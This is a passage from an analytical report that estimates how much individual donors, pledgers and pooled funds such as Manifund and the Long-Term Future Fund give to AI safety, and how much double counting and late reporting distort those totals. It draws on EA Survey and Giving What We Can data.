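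Because x counts only paid gifts, comparing it with Coefficient Giving's commitments understates individual donors' share. With an illustrative x of $20 million, the share is 3.4% if R is $565 million and 4.0% if R is $91 million lower. The difference is modest, but the comparison always understates the share while funding is growing.

### Missing and late entries

By mid-October 2026, Coefficient Giving's public lists showed $287 million in grants for the year across its AI and catastrophic-risk funds, less than it committed to AI in August alone. Manifund names three grants missing from the lists: $160 million to Resolution, more than $70 million to Redwood, and $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. Together, these three equal the total listed for the AI fund in 2026.

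Funders also revise their published figures. The GCR Opportunities Fund's 2025 total fell from $97.0 million to $85.0 million within two weeks in September 2026, presumably because Coefficient Giving changed the date or category of some grants. The Long-Term Future Fund's 2026 total rose from $0.3 million to $0.69 million in two weeks, after EA Funds added seven grants from the first quarter. SFF's main round shrank by about $1.4 million in the weeks after its announcement.

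EA Funds' public database lists 700 grants by the Long-Term Future Fund since 2017, worth $30.6 million. The organisation's own payout chart shows 823 grants worth $35.5 million, so the database is missing about 14% of the money. But the two sources agree to the dollar for 2025, at $1,156,340, so the gap in the lifetime total is not a reason to scale up the database's figure for every year by the same percentage.

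Totals based on press releases, by contrast, can be too high, because they include money that may never have been given. The Navigation Fund, the foundation of the technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety. Manifund found no evidence that the money had been given, and the announcement is no longer on the Navigation Fund's website.

### Money that passes between funders

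AISTOF's grants through Manifund are a simple case of double counting. Trace estimates that AISTOF gave $15.0 million in 2025, and AISTOF's account on Manifund shows 17 grants that year, worth $1.75 million. Manifund reports about $5.9 million in donations through its site, which should include those grants. The two totals add up to $20.9 million, but the recipients received only

$15.0 million + $5.9 million − $1.75 million = $19.15 million

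AISTOF brought the money to Manifund, so it should be subtracted from Manifund's row, which falls to $4.15 million. This hardly changes the field's total, but it matters much more for the estimate of how much non-billionaire individuals gave, because counting AISTOF's grants as gifts from Manifund's users would overstate those users' gifts by at least 42%.

Other grant money is passed on in a later year. Coefficient Giving made a three-year grant of $25.6 million to BlueDot in 2025, and BlueDot gave out about $9 million in 2026. If that $9 million came from Coefficient's grant, it was already counted in the 2025 total. But BlueDot has raised $71 million in total, and outsiders can't tell which of that money it gave out.

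The Long-Term Future Fund's contribution of about $2 million to Lightcone Commons appears in both rows of the 2026 column, so one of those rows should be about $2 million lower.

Similar overlaps affect earlier years. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) announced $21.29 million for the second half of 2023, including $9.62 million recommended by another programme, Lightspeed Grants. Listing Lightspeed separately would count that money twice. In 2024, the Future of Life Institute contributed $1 million to an SFF round on computer hardware, and its *2024 Grants* mentions the same round among its own giving.

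Subtracting every payment from one funder to another could make the total too low, though. For example, Tallinn gave Longview $1.22 million in 2024 as general support. Longview may have spent it on its own staff, who advise other donors, instead of granting it again. In that case, the payment should stay in the total.

Double counting could inflate the 2025 total only slightly. Even if all the money from AISTOF, Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund were also counted in a larger funder's row, removing it would lower the total by only $22 million, or 4%. The overlap in Longview's $60 million is harder to estimate because most of that money comes from rich donors acting on Longview's recommendations, who may also give through other funders on the list.

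Investments could be another way that money gets counted twice. Coefficient Giving has begun to invest in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies, and by default it donates the resulting shares to the Against Malaria Foundation. It expects these investments to reach hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027. The same money could appear once as AI safety funding and again as a gift to fight malaria. This would inflate any estimate of Coefficient Giving's spending across all causes, but not an AI safety total.

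### Why two counts of 2024 differ

Stephen McAleese's overview of the field, updated in January 2025, put AI safety funding for 2024 at $111.2 million, including $63.6 million from Open Philanthropy and $13.2 million from SFF. Both funders' own figures are much higher. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, reports $168 million for 2024, and a copy of SFF's homepage saved by Longterm Wiki shows $41 million.

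Almost all of the gap for SFF can be explained. McAleese counted as AI safety $13.2 million of the $19.86 million that SFF distributed in its main round. Tallinn also gave through a committee that chooses recipients itself instead of taking applications. The 28 grants for 2024 listed on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Initiative Committee* page add up to $16.6 million, and the largest was $4 million to the Canadian research institute Mila. One $100,000 grant appears twice with the same recipient and purpose, which could mean two payments or a duplicate entry.

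The last piece is the hardware round. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024), it distributed $4.1 million for chips that could help verify agreements on AI. Tallinn gave $2.7 million of this, FLI $1 million and Blake Borgeson $0.4 million. The three parts make

$19.86 million + $16.6 million + $4.1 million ≈ $40.6 million

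which rounds to SFF's $41 million.

Why McAleese excluded $6.7 million of the main round is harder to reconstruct. The round's grants for biosecurity, food security and charter cities total only about $0.7 million, so McAleese must have excluded the other $6 million or so by defining AI safety more narrowly. The overview focused on research to reduce risks from advanced AI, while the round also funded journalism, law and work on fairness.

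SFF's contribution to AI safety in 2024 was probably about $32 million. This estimate is the sum of McAleese's $13.2 million, the hardware round, and the committee's grants except those to Signal, Our World in Data and Rootclaim, which have the weakest connection to AI. It is nearly two and a half times McAleese's figure, mostly because it includes money from outside the main round.

The $104 million difference between the two figures for Coefficient Giving can be only partly explained. The $168 million figure includes security and field-building, whereas Coefficient Giving gave $46 million to technical AI safety. McAleese counted mostly research grants, so a total between those two figures, $63.6 million, is to be expected. But McAleese also took the data from the public database within weeks of the year's end, when many 2024 grants were probably still missing. Without an archived copy of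 the database, it is impossible to tell how much of the difference comes from scope and how much from late publication.

These differences greatly affect how fast the field appears to have grown. McAleese's total includes about $23 million from a US government programme, OpenAI and a fund set up by AI companies. Removing that amount and using the higher figures for the two main funders gives about $210 million. Longview, which McAleese did not list, moved less than half as much in 2024 as in 2025, so it would add perhaps $30 million. On this basis, philanthropic funding was about $240 million in 2024 and grew roughly 2.4-fold in 2025. Comparing $111 million directly with $566 million would suggest fivefold growth.

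Fewer figures are available for 2023. SFF reports $33 million across all its causes, and McAleese put Open Philanthropy at about $46 million and the Long-Term Future Fund at $4.3 million. These add up to about $83 million, but it is better to treat that total as a minimum because the same method fell far short for 2024.

### What the total leaves out

Companies probably spend more on AI safety than any funder except Coefficient Giving, but the published estimates are old. McAleese estimated $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million, by multiplying the number of safety researchers at four companies by twice their salary. Anthropic had 164 employees at the time, and McAleese guessed that 10 to 40 of them worked on safety, at $600,000 each.

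If the same proportion of Anthropic's 5,300 current employees works on safety at the same cost, the company alone spends between $190 million and $780 million a year. This estimate is crude, since Anthropic may have hired mainly salespeople and engineers, and it excludes the cost of computing power for experiments. But it suggests company spending long ago exceeded $32 million. NVIDIA has also promised computing power valued at $250 million over five years, or $50 million a year, for AI safety and security research in Britain.

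Government programmes are smaller and sometimes mix public and private money. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, runs the Alignment Project, a £27 million fund for alignment research whose backers include Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and Schmidt Sciences. AISTOF also contributed, so counting the whole fund as government money would count some philanthropic funding twice. The US National Science Foundation planned to spend $20 million on safe learning systems over 2023 and 2024, including $5 million from Open Philanthropy.

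Academic research is the hardest part to measure because estimates depend on which research counts as AI safety. McAleese's model produced estimates from $220,000 to $64 million a year, and the overview uses a figure of about $1 million, excluding the National Science Foundation's programme. The low end covers only researchers with ties to effective altruism, while the high end includes other academics whose work on topics such as robustness and transparency may make advanced AI safer, whether or not they describe it that way.

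## What do surveys of the effective altruism community show?

The EA Survey has asked thousands of people in the effective altruism movement how much they gave to charity, and to which charities. Scaled up to the whole movement, its latest figures on giving suggest that people who were not billionaires gave about $6 million to $11 million in 2019 to charities working on AI and the long-term future. The true amount could easily lie outside that range, because a few people gave most of the money and most donors didn't say which charities they gave to.

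### How the survey finds respondents

According to Rethink Priorities' *2024 version of the EA Survey*, the same team ran the survey from 2014 to 2022 and added a supplementary one in 2023. Effective altruism has no membership list, so the team cannot draw a random sample. Instead, it publishes a link and asks people to take the survey and share it. *Please Take the EA Survey 2024* invited responses from anyone "at all engaged with the EA community, however loosely".

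Survey results depend partly on where people find the link to the survey. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* compares average donations according to which link respondents followed. Those who came through social media or 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, gave less than their incomes would suggest, though most differences between links were too uncertain to interpret. If 80,000 Hours promoted the survey more heavily one year, the average donation could fall without anyone giving less.

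The 2020 edition asked people roughly how much they had donated in 2019, how much they planned to donate in 2020, what their income was, and how much they had given to particular charities. The analysts had no receipts to check these answers against, but they removed one reported donation of billions of dollars.

### What respondents gave in 2019

The 2020 survey had 2,056 respondents, of whom 1,423 answered the question about past donations. They reported giving a total of $10,695,926. The median was $528 and the mean was $7,516, both including people who gave nothing. Giving $9,972 was enough to be in the top tenth. So about nine in ten of those who answered would count as small donors here (under $10,000 a year), even if all their donations had gone to AI safety.

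Rethink Priorities reports that 1.3% of donors gave $6.4 million, or 60% of the total. The code in its online supplement, *Donation*, shows that the 1.3% is a share of all respondents, including those who gave nothing or skipped the question. These 26 people gave an average of about $248,000 each.

One of the 26 gave far more than the average. For any set of gifts g, the largest gift must be at least

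Σg² / Σg

The published mean and standard deviation for Britain imply that one British respondent gave at least $1.6 million, or 15% of the money in the whole survey. If that person had not seen the survey link, the total would have been at most $9.1 million.

About 15% of the people who stated a career were earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate, and they gave nearly half of the money. Six people with incomes of at least $1 million gave 35% of the money.

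About 18% of respondents also said in 2020 that they were saving money to donate later. The average amount, counting everyone else as zero, was $17,175, for a total of about $35 million. This was more than three times what respondents had donated in 2019. Rethink Priorities put this result in an appendix because some people may have had only a vague intention to give, and because adding savings to donations could count the same money twice. Savings, like pledges, don't count as funding until a charity receives them, but they show that one year's donations can be a poor guide to later years.

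### From the sample to the whole movement

Rethink Priorities estimates that non-billionaire effective altruists gave $43.6 million to all causes in 2019. The calculation is

$10,695,926 × (1 + 0.445 / 2) / 0.3 ≈ $43.6 million

The 0.445 is the ratio of respondents who skipped the donation question (633) to those who answered it. Rethink Priorities assumes that those who skipped it gave half as much on average as those who answered, so it adds half of 0.445, or about 22%, to the total. This seems a reasonable compromise, since some people probably skipped the question because they had given nothing, while others may have been reluctant to disclose a large gift.

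The 0.3 accounts for people who didn't take the survey. Earlier estimates suggested that about 40% of very highly engaged effective altruists complete it, compared with about 20% of Giving What We Can members, who pledge to donate at least a tenth of their income. Rethink Priorities uses the average, 30%.

Dividing by 0.3 assumes that people who did not take the survey gave as much on average as those who did. Less engaged people probably take the survey less often, and many of them may give little, which would make the estimate too high. But people with high incomes have less time for surveys and more money to donate, which would make it too low. One more respondent who gave $1.6 million would have raised the estimate by about $6.5 million.

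Averaging the two completion rates, 40% and 20%, also gives a lower result than averaging their multipliers. Dividing by the average rate of 30% is the same as multiplying by 3.33. The multipliers for the two rates are 2.5 and 5, which average 3.75 and give $49 million.

The footnote explaining the calculation is ambiguous. It says to multiply the total by 1 + 0.445 and divide by 2, which would give only $25.8 million after dividing by 0.3. It also calls the 20% and 40% figures estimates of "nonresponse", although the main text makes clear they are the proportions who complete the survey. The code in the supplement resolves both ambiguities and produces $43.6 million.

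David Moss, who works on the survey, made a separate estimate with a range for each uncertain input. The midpoint was $78 million, with a 95% range of $41 million to $140 million. If the rest of the calculation stayed the same, $78 million would mean that about 17% of effective altruists take the survey, while $41 million would mean 32% and $140 million would mean 9%. Rethink Priorities describes its own figure as perhaps very conservative and warns readers not to take it too seriously.

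The table shows how much each assumption matters. The last column is 13.5% of each total, roughly the proportion of gifts with a known destination that went to long-term and AI charities.

| Assumption | All causes, $ million | Long-term and AI charities, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Published calculation | 43.6 | 5.9 |
| Footnote taken literally | 25.8 | 3.5 |
| People who skipped the question gave nothing | 35.7 | 4.8 |
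| People who skipped the question gave as much as others | 51.5 | 7.0 |
| 40% of effective altruists take the survey | 32.7 | 4.4 |
| 20% of effective altruists take the survey | 65.4 | 8.8 |
| Moss's midpoint | 78 | 10.5 |
| Moss's 95% range | 41 to 140 | 5.5 to 18.9 |

Some outside evidence supports a figure closer to Moss's. Rethink Priorities cites an estimate by Ben Todd that the movement gave $420 million a year, of which 20%, or $84 million, came from neither Open Philanthropy nor other donors to GiveWell. The comparison is rough because the $84 million could include gifts from billionaires and excludes gifts that effective altruists made through GiveWell.

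### How much of it went to AI safety

Only 429 respondents said where any of their donations went. Rethink Priorities sorted these donations into four named categories and "Other". The survey offered a fixed list of charities and funds and let respondents add others.

| Category | Donors | Total | Share of the four | Options on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global health and poverty | 266 | $1,703,870 | 55.0% | Six, including GiveWell and the Against Malaria Foundation |
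| Animal welfare | 117 | $645,086 | 20.8% | Five, including The Humane League |
| Long-term and AI | 78 | $418,403 | 13.5% | MIRI and the Long-Term Future Fund |
| Effective altruism organisations | 74 | $330,910 | 10.7% | Five, including 80,000 Hours |

Rethink Priorities did not extend its $43.6 million estimate to AI safety. Doing so here means assuming that the rest of the movement's money was divided in the same way:

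0.135 × $43.6 million ≈ $5.9 million

With Moss's midpoint, the result is $10.5 million. For comparison, $5.9 million is about 9% of the $63.2 million that Open Philanthropy granted for AI risk in 2019.

The 13.5% is much less certain than it looks. It is based on four categories that contain $3.1 million, or 29% of what respondents said they had given. It also depends heavily on one respondent, who gave at least $145,000 of the $418,403, by the same calculation as for the British donor. Without that gift, the proportion would be at most 9.2%, and the $5.9 million would fall to about $4 million.

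The gifts whose destinations are missing matter even more. The British respondent who gave at least $1.6 million must have rated a longtermist cause (one that aims mainly to protect the long-term future) at least as high as any other, because gifts from people who rated another cause higher varied too little to include one so large. No category contains a gift of more than about $450,000 from a single donor, so at least part of this person's money is missing from the breakdown. If $1 million of it went to AI safety, long-term and AI charities would have received 35% of the money instead of 13.5%.

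Respondents who rated a longtermist cause at least as high as any other gave about 60% of the money in the survey. Some of them clearly supported other causes too, since global health received the most. But it would be surprising if only 13.5% of all gifts reflected the priorities of the people who gave most of the money, so that figure is probably too low, though the survey cannot show by how much.

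#### Which charities the category includes

The "Long-term and AI" category covers only two recipients, MIRI and the Long-Term Future Fund. All the money for MIRI counts as AI safety funding, but the fund also supported work on other risks, such as pandemics. Rethink Priorities does not publish separate totals for the two. As an illustration, if half of the category's money went to the fund, and the fund spent half of that on AI, then AI safety would have received 75% of the category. That would reduce $5.9 million to $4.4 million and $10.5 million to $7.9 million.

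Some AI safety gifts are probably outside the long-term and AI category. The "Other" category contains about $375,000, including gifts to charities that respondents wrote in and to the Center for Applied Rationality, which taught reasoning skills. A donor to a university group working on AI safety would have had to write it in. If all the "Other" money had gone to AI safety, the long-term and AI share would have been 23%. If none had, adding "Other" to the total would have lowered the share to 12%. The code counts one global health fund in both "Other" and the global health category, so the 12% is slightly too low.

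Counting gifts instead of dollars gives a similar result once the count is corrected. Rethink Priorities first reported that 5.6% of 1,462 gifts to named charities went to long-term and AI charities. Its later run of the analysis, *Donations*, found 715 gifts and put the proportion at 11.5%. The dollar totals did not change. The first count probably included most gifts twice, once in the original currency and once in dollars.

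The category has only two recipients, MIRI and the Long-Term Future Fund, so readers can check the estimate against their accounts. If the two together received less than $5.9 million from non-billionaires in 2019, then either the 13.5% figure or the total for the movement is too high.

### Giving from 2017 to 2020

The survey shows no clear growth in giving during these years. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019* reports $16.1 million in donations for 2018, with a median of $684. Both figures were lower for 2019. The total fell partly because fewer people answered the donation question, down from 1,704 in 2019 to 1,423 in 2020.

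New members tend to give less. Excluding people who joined in the year of the survey, the median gift was $832 for 2017, $990 for 2018 and $761 for 2019. Rethink Priorities sees no strong trend and warns that the people who respond differ from year to year.

A few large donors account for much of the fall in total donations from $16.1 million in 2018 to $10.7 million in 2019. The 23 or so people who gave more than $100,000 in 2018 gave a total of $9.1 million, while the 26 largest donors of 2019 gave $6.4 million. This $2.7 million difference is half of the overall fall.

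The 2018 figures also give the best breakdown by size of gift. Donors who gave up to $10,000 across all causes made up 89% of the sample and gave 15% of the money. Those who gave between $10,000 and $100,000 gave another 28%, and those who gave more than $100,000 gave 57%. If gifts to AI safety followed the same pattern, a survey that missed only the 23 largest donors would count less than half of the money.

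The most recent information on amounts is what people planned to give in 2020. The 1,402 respondents who answered planned to give an average of $9,993, or about $14 million in total. This is 31% more than they reported giving in 2019, but plans are not a reliable forecast. Rethink Priorities matched 441 people between the 2019 and 2020 surveys, and these people typically gave slightly more than they had planned. For all respondents, though, the median gift was about $450 below the median plan. People who keep to their plans may be more willing to answer a second survey.

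### What later surveys still measure

The survey has not asked about donation amounts since 2020. The team dropped the questions mainly to shorten the survey, but also because income and donations are sensitive subjects. It reasoned that data on the movement's total giving was available elsewhere. Those other sources do not link a person's gifts to their income, career and priorities, as the survey did. The planned reports listed in Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2024* cover demographics, how people get involved, cause priorities, community information and geography, but not donations.

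In the 2024 edition, earning to give was the main strategy of 15% of respondents, up from 10.2% in 2022. This could mean more money for charities, but the number of people earning to give is a poor guide to how much they donate. In the 2020 data, the median person on this path gave only $2,000, or 4.6% of their income. Figures from before 2020 are also hard to compare with later ones, because the 2018 and 2019 surveys asked which career people planned to follow, while the 2020 survey asked about their current career. The proportion earning to give fell from 28% to 15% between the 2019 and 2020 surveys, probably in large part because of the new wording.

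Ballan reports in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* that about 70% of respondents in 2024 rated AI risk as a top or near-top priority, and that its average rating has risen steadily since the survey first included it. On average, respondents thought longtermist causes should receive 35% of the movement's resources.

The 35% figure is the share of the whole movement's resources, including people's time, that respondents thought should go to the cause, so it does not measure their own donations. AI safety probably receives less than 35% of those. According to Ballan, less engaged respondents cared more about global health and less about AI than highly engaged ones. The less engaged respondents were also about twice as likely to be earning to give (21% compared with 10%). Many of the most committed supporters of AI safety work on it directly, often for a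 modest salary, so they may have less to donate.

### Can the 2019 figures be scaled to today?

The 2019 figures cannot be scaled to 2025 or 2026 with useful precision, though adjusting for changes in who responds is fairly easy. Between the 2020 and 2024 surveys, the share of respondents in full-time work rose from 49% to 57%, while the share who were undergraduates fell from 18% to 9%. In 2019, full-time workers gave $10,048 on average and undergraduates gave $450. If those averages had stayed the same, these shifts would raise the mean gift by about 10%.

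The proportion going to AI safety is harder to update. It could still be 13.5%, or it could have risen as far as the 35% that respondents would like longtermist causes to receive. Combining these two values with the 10% increase and the two estimates for the whole movement gives

- low: $43.6 million × 1.1 × 0.135 ≈ $6.5 million
- high: $78 million × 1.1 × 0.35 ≈ $30 million

The high figure is more than four times the low one, even though the calculation leaves out inflation, pay rises and any change in the size of the movement. Just under 2,100 people responded in both 2020 and 2024, which could mean that the movement did not grow or that it grew while a smaller proportion of its members answered.

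The largest donors are the main reason to distrust any such projection. In 2019, 26 people gave 60% of the money. Since then, employees of AI companies have acquired fortunes that almost no one in the 2020 survey could have had. If one of them gave $10 million to AI safety, that gift alone would exceed the $5.9 million estimated for all of 2019. A survey with about 2,000 respondents might easily miss that person, and scaling up the 2019 average would not account for the gift.

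The survey is still useful for checking other estimates. Anyone who claims that small and mid-size donors within effective altruism now give $100 million a year to AI safety would have to explain how that giving grew at least ninefold from $10.5 million or less in 2019. An estimate of $1 million would be equally hard to believe, since the respondents who named their charities gave over $400,000 to just two organisations.

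### Donors outside effective altruism

Dividing by 0.3 accounts for effective altruists who did not take the survey, but not for donors outside the movement. The estimate leaves out someone who reads about AI risk in a newspaper and sends $500 to an advocacy group, and a cryptocurrency investor who supports MIRI but has no interest in effective altruism.

Let E be what non-billionaire effective altruists give to AI safety, and let q be the proportion of x, all non-billionaire giving to AI safety, that comes from outside the movement. Then

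x = E / (1 − q)

If E is $5.9 million, x would be $8.4 million with a q of 30%, and $14.8 million with a q of 60%. The EA Survey cannot be used to estimate q, because it does not try to reach donors who do not identify with effective altruism. AI safety charities could estimate q by asking their own donors whether they identify with effective altruism and weighting the answers by gift size.

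## What do pledge reports and pooled funds show?

Donors who record their gifts with the pledge organisation Giving What We Can probably give between $3.5 million and $10 million a year to AI safety. Public funds and donation platforms received perhaps $5.5 million to $16 million from individuals for AI safety in 2025. Many pledgers give through these same funds, so adding the two ranges would count some gifts twice.

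Pledge reports and pooled funds rely less on memory than the EA Survey does, since many of their figures come from actual payments. But few of the organisations publish how much of the money goes to AI safety.

### What Giving What We Can records

Members take either the 10% Pledge, which runs until they retire, or a Trial Pledge for a limited time. Anyone can also donate through the organisation's website without pledging. Its database therefore includes both donations made through the website and gifts that pledgers made elsewhere and recorded themselves.

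According to Giving What We Can's *2025 Impact evaluation*, roughly 20,000 donors and pledgers record over $80 million in donations a year across all causes, or about $4,000 each on average. The organization's *What we achieved together* (2025) also puts the 2024 total at $80 million. People who give between $10,000 and $100,000 a year contribute the largest share, and several pledgers now give more than $1 million.

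Less than half of this money seems to pass through the website. *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (Moore, 2026) estimates that Giving What We Can moved about $30 million to high-impact charities in 2025. Most of the other $50 million was probably self-reported, so it also appears in the accounts of the charity or platform that received it.

The pledge total may include money from at least one billionaire. According to Moore, Anthropic's Dario Amodei took the 10% Pledge as a student. He is now a billionaire, and the total includes any gifts he records.

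A separate analysis of 2023 and 2024 has the opposite problem, because it can leave out large donors who are not billionaires. Giving What We Can counted $66.9 million in pledge gifts over the two years and $23.5 million in website payments from people without a pledge, or about $45 million a year. It excluded pledgers who averaged more than $1 million a year, and donors without a pledge in any year when they gave more than about $140,000. It had found no sign that it influenced how much these people gave. Excluding them makes sense when an organisation is measuring its own influence, but these cutoffs would also exclude someone worth $50 million who has no pledge and would have given $500,000 anyway.

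The exclusions remove a lot of money. At least $28.5 million of the pledge gifts date from 2023, which leaves no more than about $38 million for 2024. Even if all the website payments also came in 2024, the analysis would cover only $62 million of that year's $80 million, leaving out at least $18 million. Most of that probably came from the excluded donors.

Giving is uneven even without them. In 2023, 18 major donors gave $6.2 million, an average of $343,000. The other 2,826 pledgers in the same data gave $22.3 million, or about $7,900 each.

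#### Gifts that pledgers do not record

Whitfield (2025) found in *Giving What We Can's 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation* that about 30% of people who take the 10% Pledge are still recording donations five years later. Recording is voluntary, so the others could still be giving. About 8,300 people took the pledge between 2009 and 2022, and roughly a third of them recorded a gift in 2023. If the other 5,500 had each given $7,900, the total would have been $43 million higher, or two and a half times as large.

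Giving What We Can surveyed its pledgers and then followed up with people who had neither answered nor recorded a donation for 2023. The replies suggested that many of them do not give to effective charities. Whitfield has limited confidence in this result because the sample was very small, but it is still a reason not to scale the total up much to account for such pledgers.

Records can also overstate gifts. A pledger might enter a monthly donation, later cancel it, and forget to update the record. Giving What We Can now asks people to confirm recurring gifts every year, but it did not do so in 2023 or 2024. In its model of a Trial Pledge's value, the research group CEARCH uses a recording adjustment of 0.80 and a reporting adjustment of 1.10, which together would lower the recorded total by 12%. Because there are errors in both directions, leaving the total as it is seems reasonable.

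### From all causes to AI safety

An older, rough estimate put Giving What We Can's contribution to AI safety at about $1 million a year. It was calculated by taking 10% of the $22.7 million that members gave in 2021 as the amount for longtermist charities ($2.27 million) and assuming that a little under half of that went to AI safety.

The $22.7 million leaves out people who used the website without pledging. The 10% is also slightly low. Giving What We Can's 2020–2022 impact evaluation put 11% of pledge gifts and 15% of other gifts under "creating a better future", a category that includes AI and other long-term risks. Another 17% of pledge gifts and 29% of other gifts went to multiple or unknown causes. Excluding that money raises the shares to 13.3% and 21.1%. These could still be too low for AI safety. The evaluators classified only charities and funds that had received more than $500,000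 over the three years, and many AI safety groups are smaller than that.

The last step has the least evidence. Judging by which organisations received the money, AI safety probably got more than half of the category's funding, but no published split confirms this. If it received 50% to 80%, members gave it $1.5 million to $2.4 million in 2021. The shortcut's estimate was therefore probably too low even for its own year.

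Applying the same shares to the yearly averages for 2023 and 2024 gives

0.133 × $33.5 million + 0.211 × $11.7 million ≈ $6.9 million

for long-term causes, and $3.5 million to $5.5 million for AI safety. If the excluded donors divided their money in the same way, the full $80 million would imply $6 million to $10 million.

That second range could easily be wrong, because a single donor can change it. One of the gifts Whitfield excluded was $10 million to the Giving Green Fund, which supports work on climate change. A gift of that size to AI safety would at least double the estimate. The split by cause is also several years old, and interest in AI risk within effective altruism has grown since then.

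### Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund

Longview Philanthropy reports that 2,171 donors gave $1.5 million to its Emerging Challenges Fund in 2025, a mean of $691. The mean is low partly because Longview steers larger donors to its private funds. The $1.5 million is about 2.5% of the roughly $60 million that Longview directed that year, so counting Longview's whole total as small donations would overstate them about fortyfold.

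The fund covers catastrophic risks from new technology in general, but its six grants in 2025 went mainly to AI work. The recipients worked on AI policy in the United States and Europe, trained people for government jobs, and tested what AI systems can do. One grant supported talks between the United States and China on AI and arms control, and another paid for research on whether AI could make biological attacks easier. Perhaps 75% to 100% of the money counts as AI safety funding, depending on how strictly one defines the term.

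Longview is closing the Emerging Challenges Fund after a last round of grants in late 2026. The closure also affects donors to Giving What We Can's Risks and Resilience Fund, which since 2023 has passed its donations on to the Emerging Challenges Fund and EA Funds' Long-Term Future Fund. *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* explains that Giving What We Can will hold donations received from October 2026 pending new evaluations. Some will probably go to Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund, and the rest may stay unspent until 2027. Researchers can therefore no longer assume that gifts to the Risks and Resilience Fund will go mostly to AI safety.

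### The Long-Term Future Fund and its successor

In 2022, direct donations made up about half of the Long-Term Future Fund's income. Open Philanthropy supplied about 40%, and other institutions gave the rest. The fund was paying out $5 million to $6 million a year in this period. If its income was similar, direct donors gave it $2.5 million to $3 million that year. This amount may include large gifts from very rich people, who can also donate directly.

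The following year provides a firmer number. Open Philanthropy stopped guaranteeing the fund a fixed amount and offered to match donations instead. According to EA Funds' *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now*, it would give $2 for every $1 from other donors, up to $3.5 million per fund. By December 21, 2023, donors had used up the whole match, EA Funds reported. They must therefore have given at least

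$3.5 million / 2 = $1.75 million

A researcher who saw only the fund's income would find $5.25 million, two thirds of it from Open Philanthropy. The match had a ceiling, so donors may have given more than $1.75 million.

For 2025, the fund's grants are a poor guide to its income. It granted only $1.16 million that year, but it still had about $3.7 million when it closed in August 2026. Manifund found a further $1.52 million of grants for 2026 in EA Funds' payout chart. Ignoring running costs, and writing B for the fund's balance at the start of 2025, its income over those twenty months was

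$1.16 million + $1.52 million + $3.7 million − B ≈ $6.4 million − B

The fund took in about $3.8 million a year if B was zero, or about $2 million a year if B was $3 million. Institutions could have given some of this, as they did in 2022, so individuals may have given between $1 million and $3.8 million a year. By this time nearly all the fund's work concerned AI.

The remaining $3.7 million comes from earlier donations. EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* sets aside about $2.8 million for existing applicants and other longtermist projects, mostly through Lightcone Commons, and about $0.9 million as a seed grant for the new Transformative AI Fund. Counting the seed grant as a 2026 donation would count the original donations twice.

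EA Funds announced that the Transformative AI Fund aims to raise several times as much. The fund takes donations through Giving What We Can, which has not evaluated it and so does not yet recommend it. EA Funds has promised a first quarterly report before the end of 2026, but the report will cover the fund's grants, and this estimate needs a list of donations by size.

### Manifund

Manifund received about $5.9 million in donations in 2025, or $4.15 million without the grants that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund made through it. Individuals gave at most $4.15 million, since other institutions may also use the site.

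Nearly half of that may have gone through regrantors, people who each get a budget from Manifund to spend on projects they choose. Manifund reports that 13 regrantors gave away $2 million in 2025. The donors are whoever funded those budgets, since the regrantors could not have kept the money. But each grant appears under the regrantor's name, so it can be mistaken for a personal donation.

Those donors were probably few and fairly rich. Manifund had raised $2.25 million for the 2025 programme when it announced its first ten regrantors, and it recommended regranting as an option for people who give $50,000 a year or more. If every donor gave at least that much, there were at most 45 of them. They would be mid-size or large donors by the standard used here, so Manifund's donors would be quite unlike the Emerging Challenges Fund's, although the two programmes raised similar sums.

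For 2026, Manifund is asking regrantors who work at AI companies to fund part of their own budgets. A regrantor who puts in $100,000 and spends $200,000 would have donated only half the money listed under their name.

Manifund had taken in $7.05 million by November 1, 2026, including $2.77 million from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. That leaves $4.28 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Anton Makiievskyi paid for a $1 million round that supported 33 of 581 applicants at grantmaking.ai, a new project housed under Manifund. If Manifund's total includes that round, he supplied almost a quarter of the $4.28 million.

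### National platforms and Founders Pledge

Many countries have a donation platform that lets residents deduct gifts to effective charities from their taxes. Moore estimates that these platforms raised $64 million in 2025, up from $44 million a year earlier. Effektiv Spenden, which serves Germany, Austria and Switzerland, raised about $35 million of the 2025 total. The Dutch platform Doneer Effectief raised more than $5 million, and the platforms in Australia, Norway, Canada, Spain, Sweden and New Zealand each raised more than $1 million.

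Effektiv Spenden has a fund for AI safety, but most of the money on national platforms goes to other causes. Giving What We Can's pledgers gave about 7% to 11% of their money to AI safety, based on the shares used above, and European platforms seem to emphasize climate change more. If 2% to 10% of the money on national platforms went to AI safety, that would be $1.3 million to $6.4 million. The lower end is a guess.

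A total for the whole sector gives a rough check on this. Moore counts about $490 million moved by effective giving organisations in 2025, excluding Coefficient Giving and GiveWell. About 20% of that, or $98 million, went to global catastrophic risks. By the same count, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview moved about $30 million each, the Astralis Foundation more than $10 million, and the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio more than $5 million. That leaves about $23 million from all other organisations for all catastrophic risks. The percentages are rounded and Moore produced them with help from an AI model, so the remainder could be twice as large or close to zero. Even so, it seems unlikely that national platforms are moving $50 million to AI safety unnoticed.

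Part of that $23 million belongs to Founders Pledge, whose members are entrepreneurs who promise to donate some of what they earn from selling their companies. Founders Pledge reports that it directed $196 million to its recommended causes in 2025. But its catastrophic-risk programme focused on rivalry between the United States, Russia and China, according to its *Reducing global catastrophic risks*, though it also supported some work on AI and biosecurity. Without a figure for AI alone or information on which members are billionaires, it is better to leave Founders Pledge out than to guess.

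The number of donors is less certain than the amount of money. Moore estimates that the whole sector had about 86,000 donors in 2025, up from 69,000, but people who give through several organisations may be counted more than once. The figure also covers all causes, so dividing a total for AI safety by 86,000 would give a meaningless average.

### Counting each gift once

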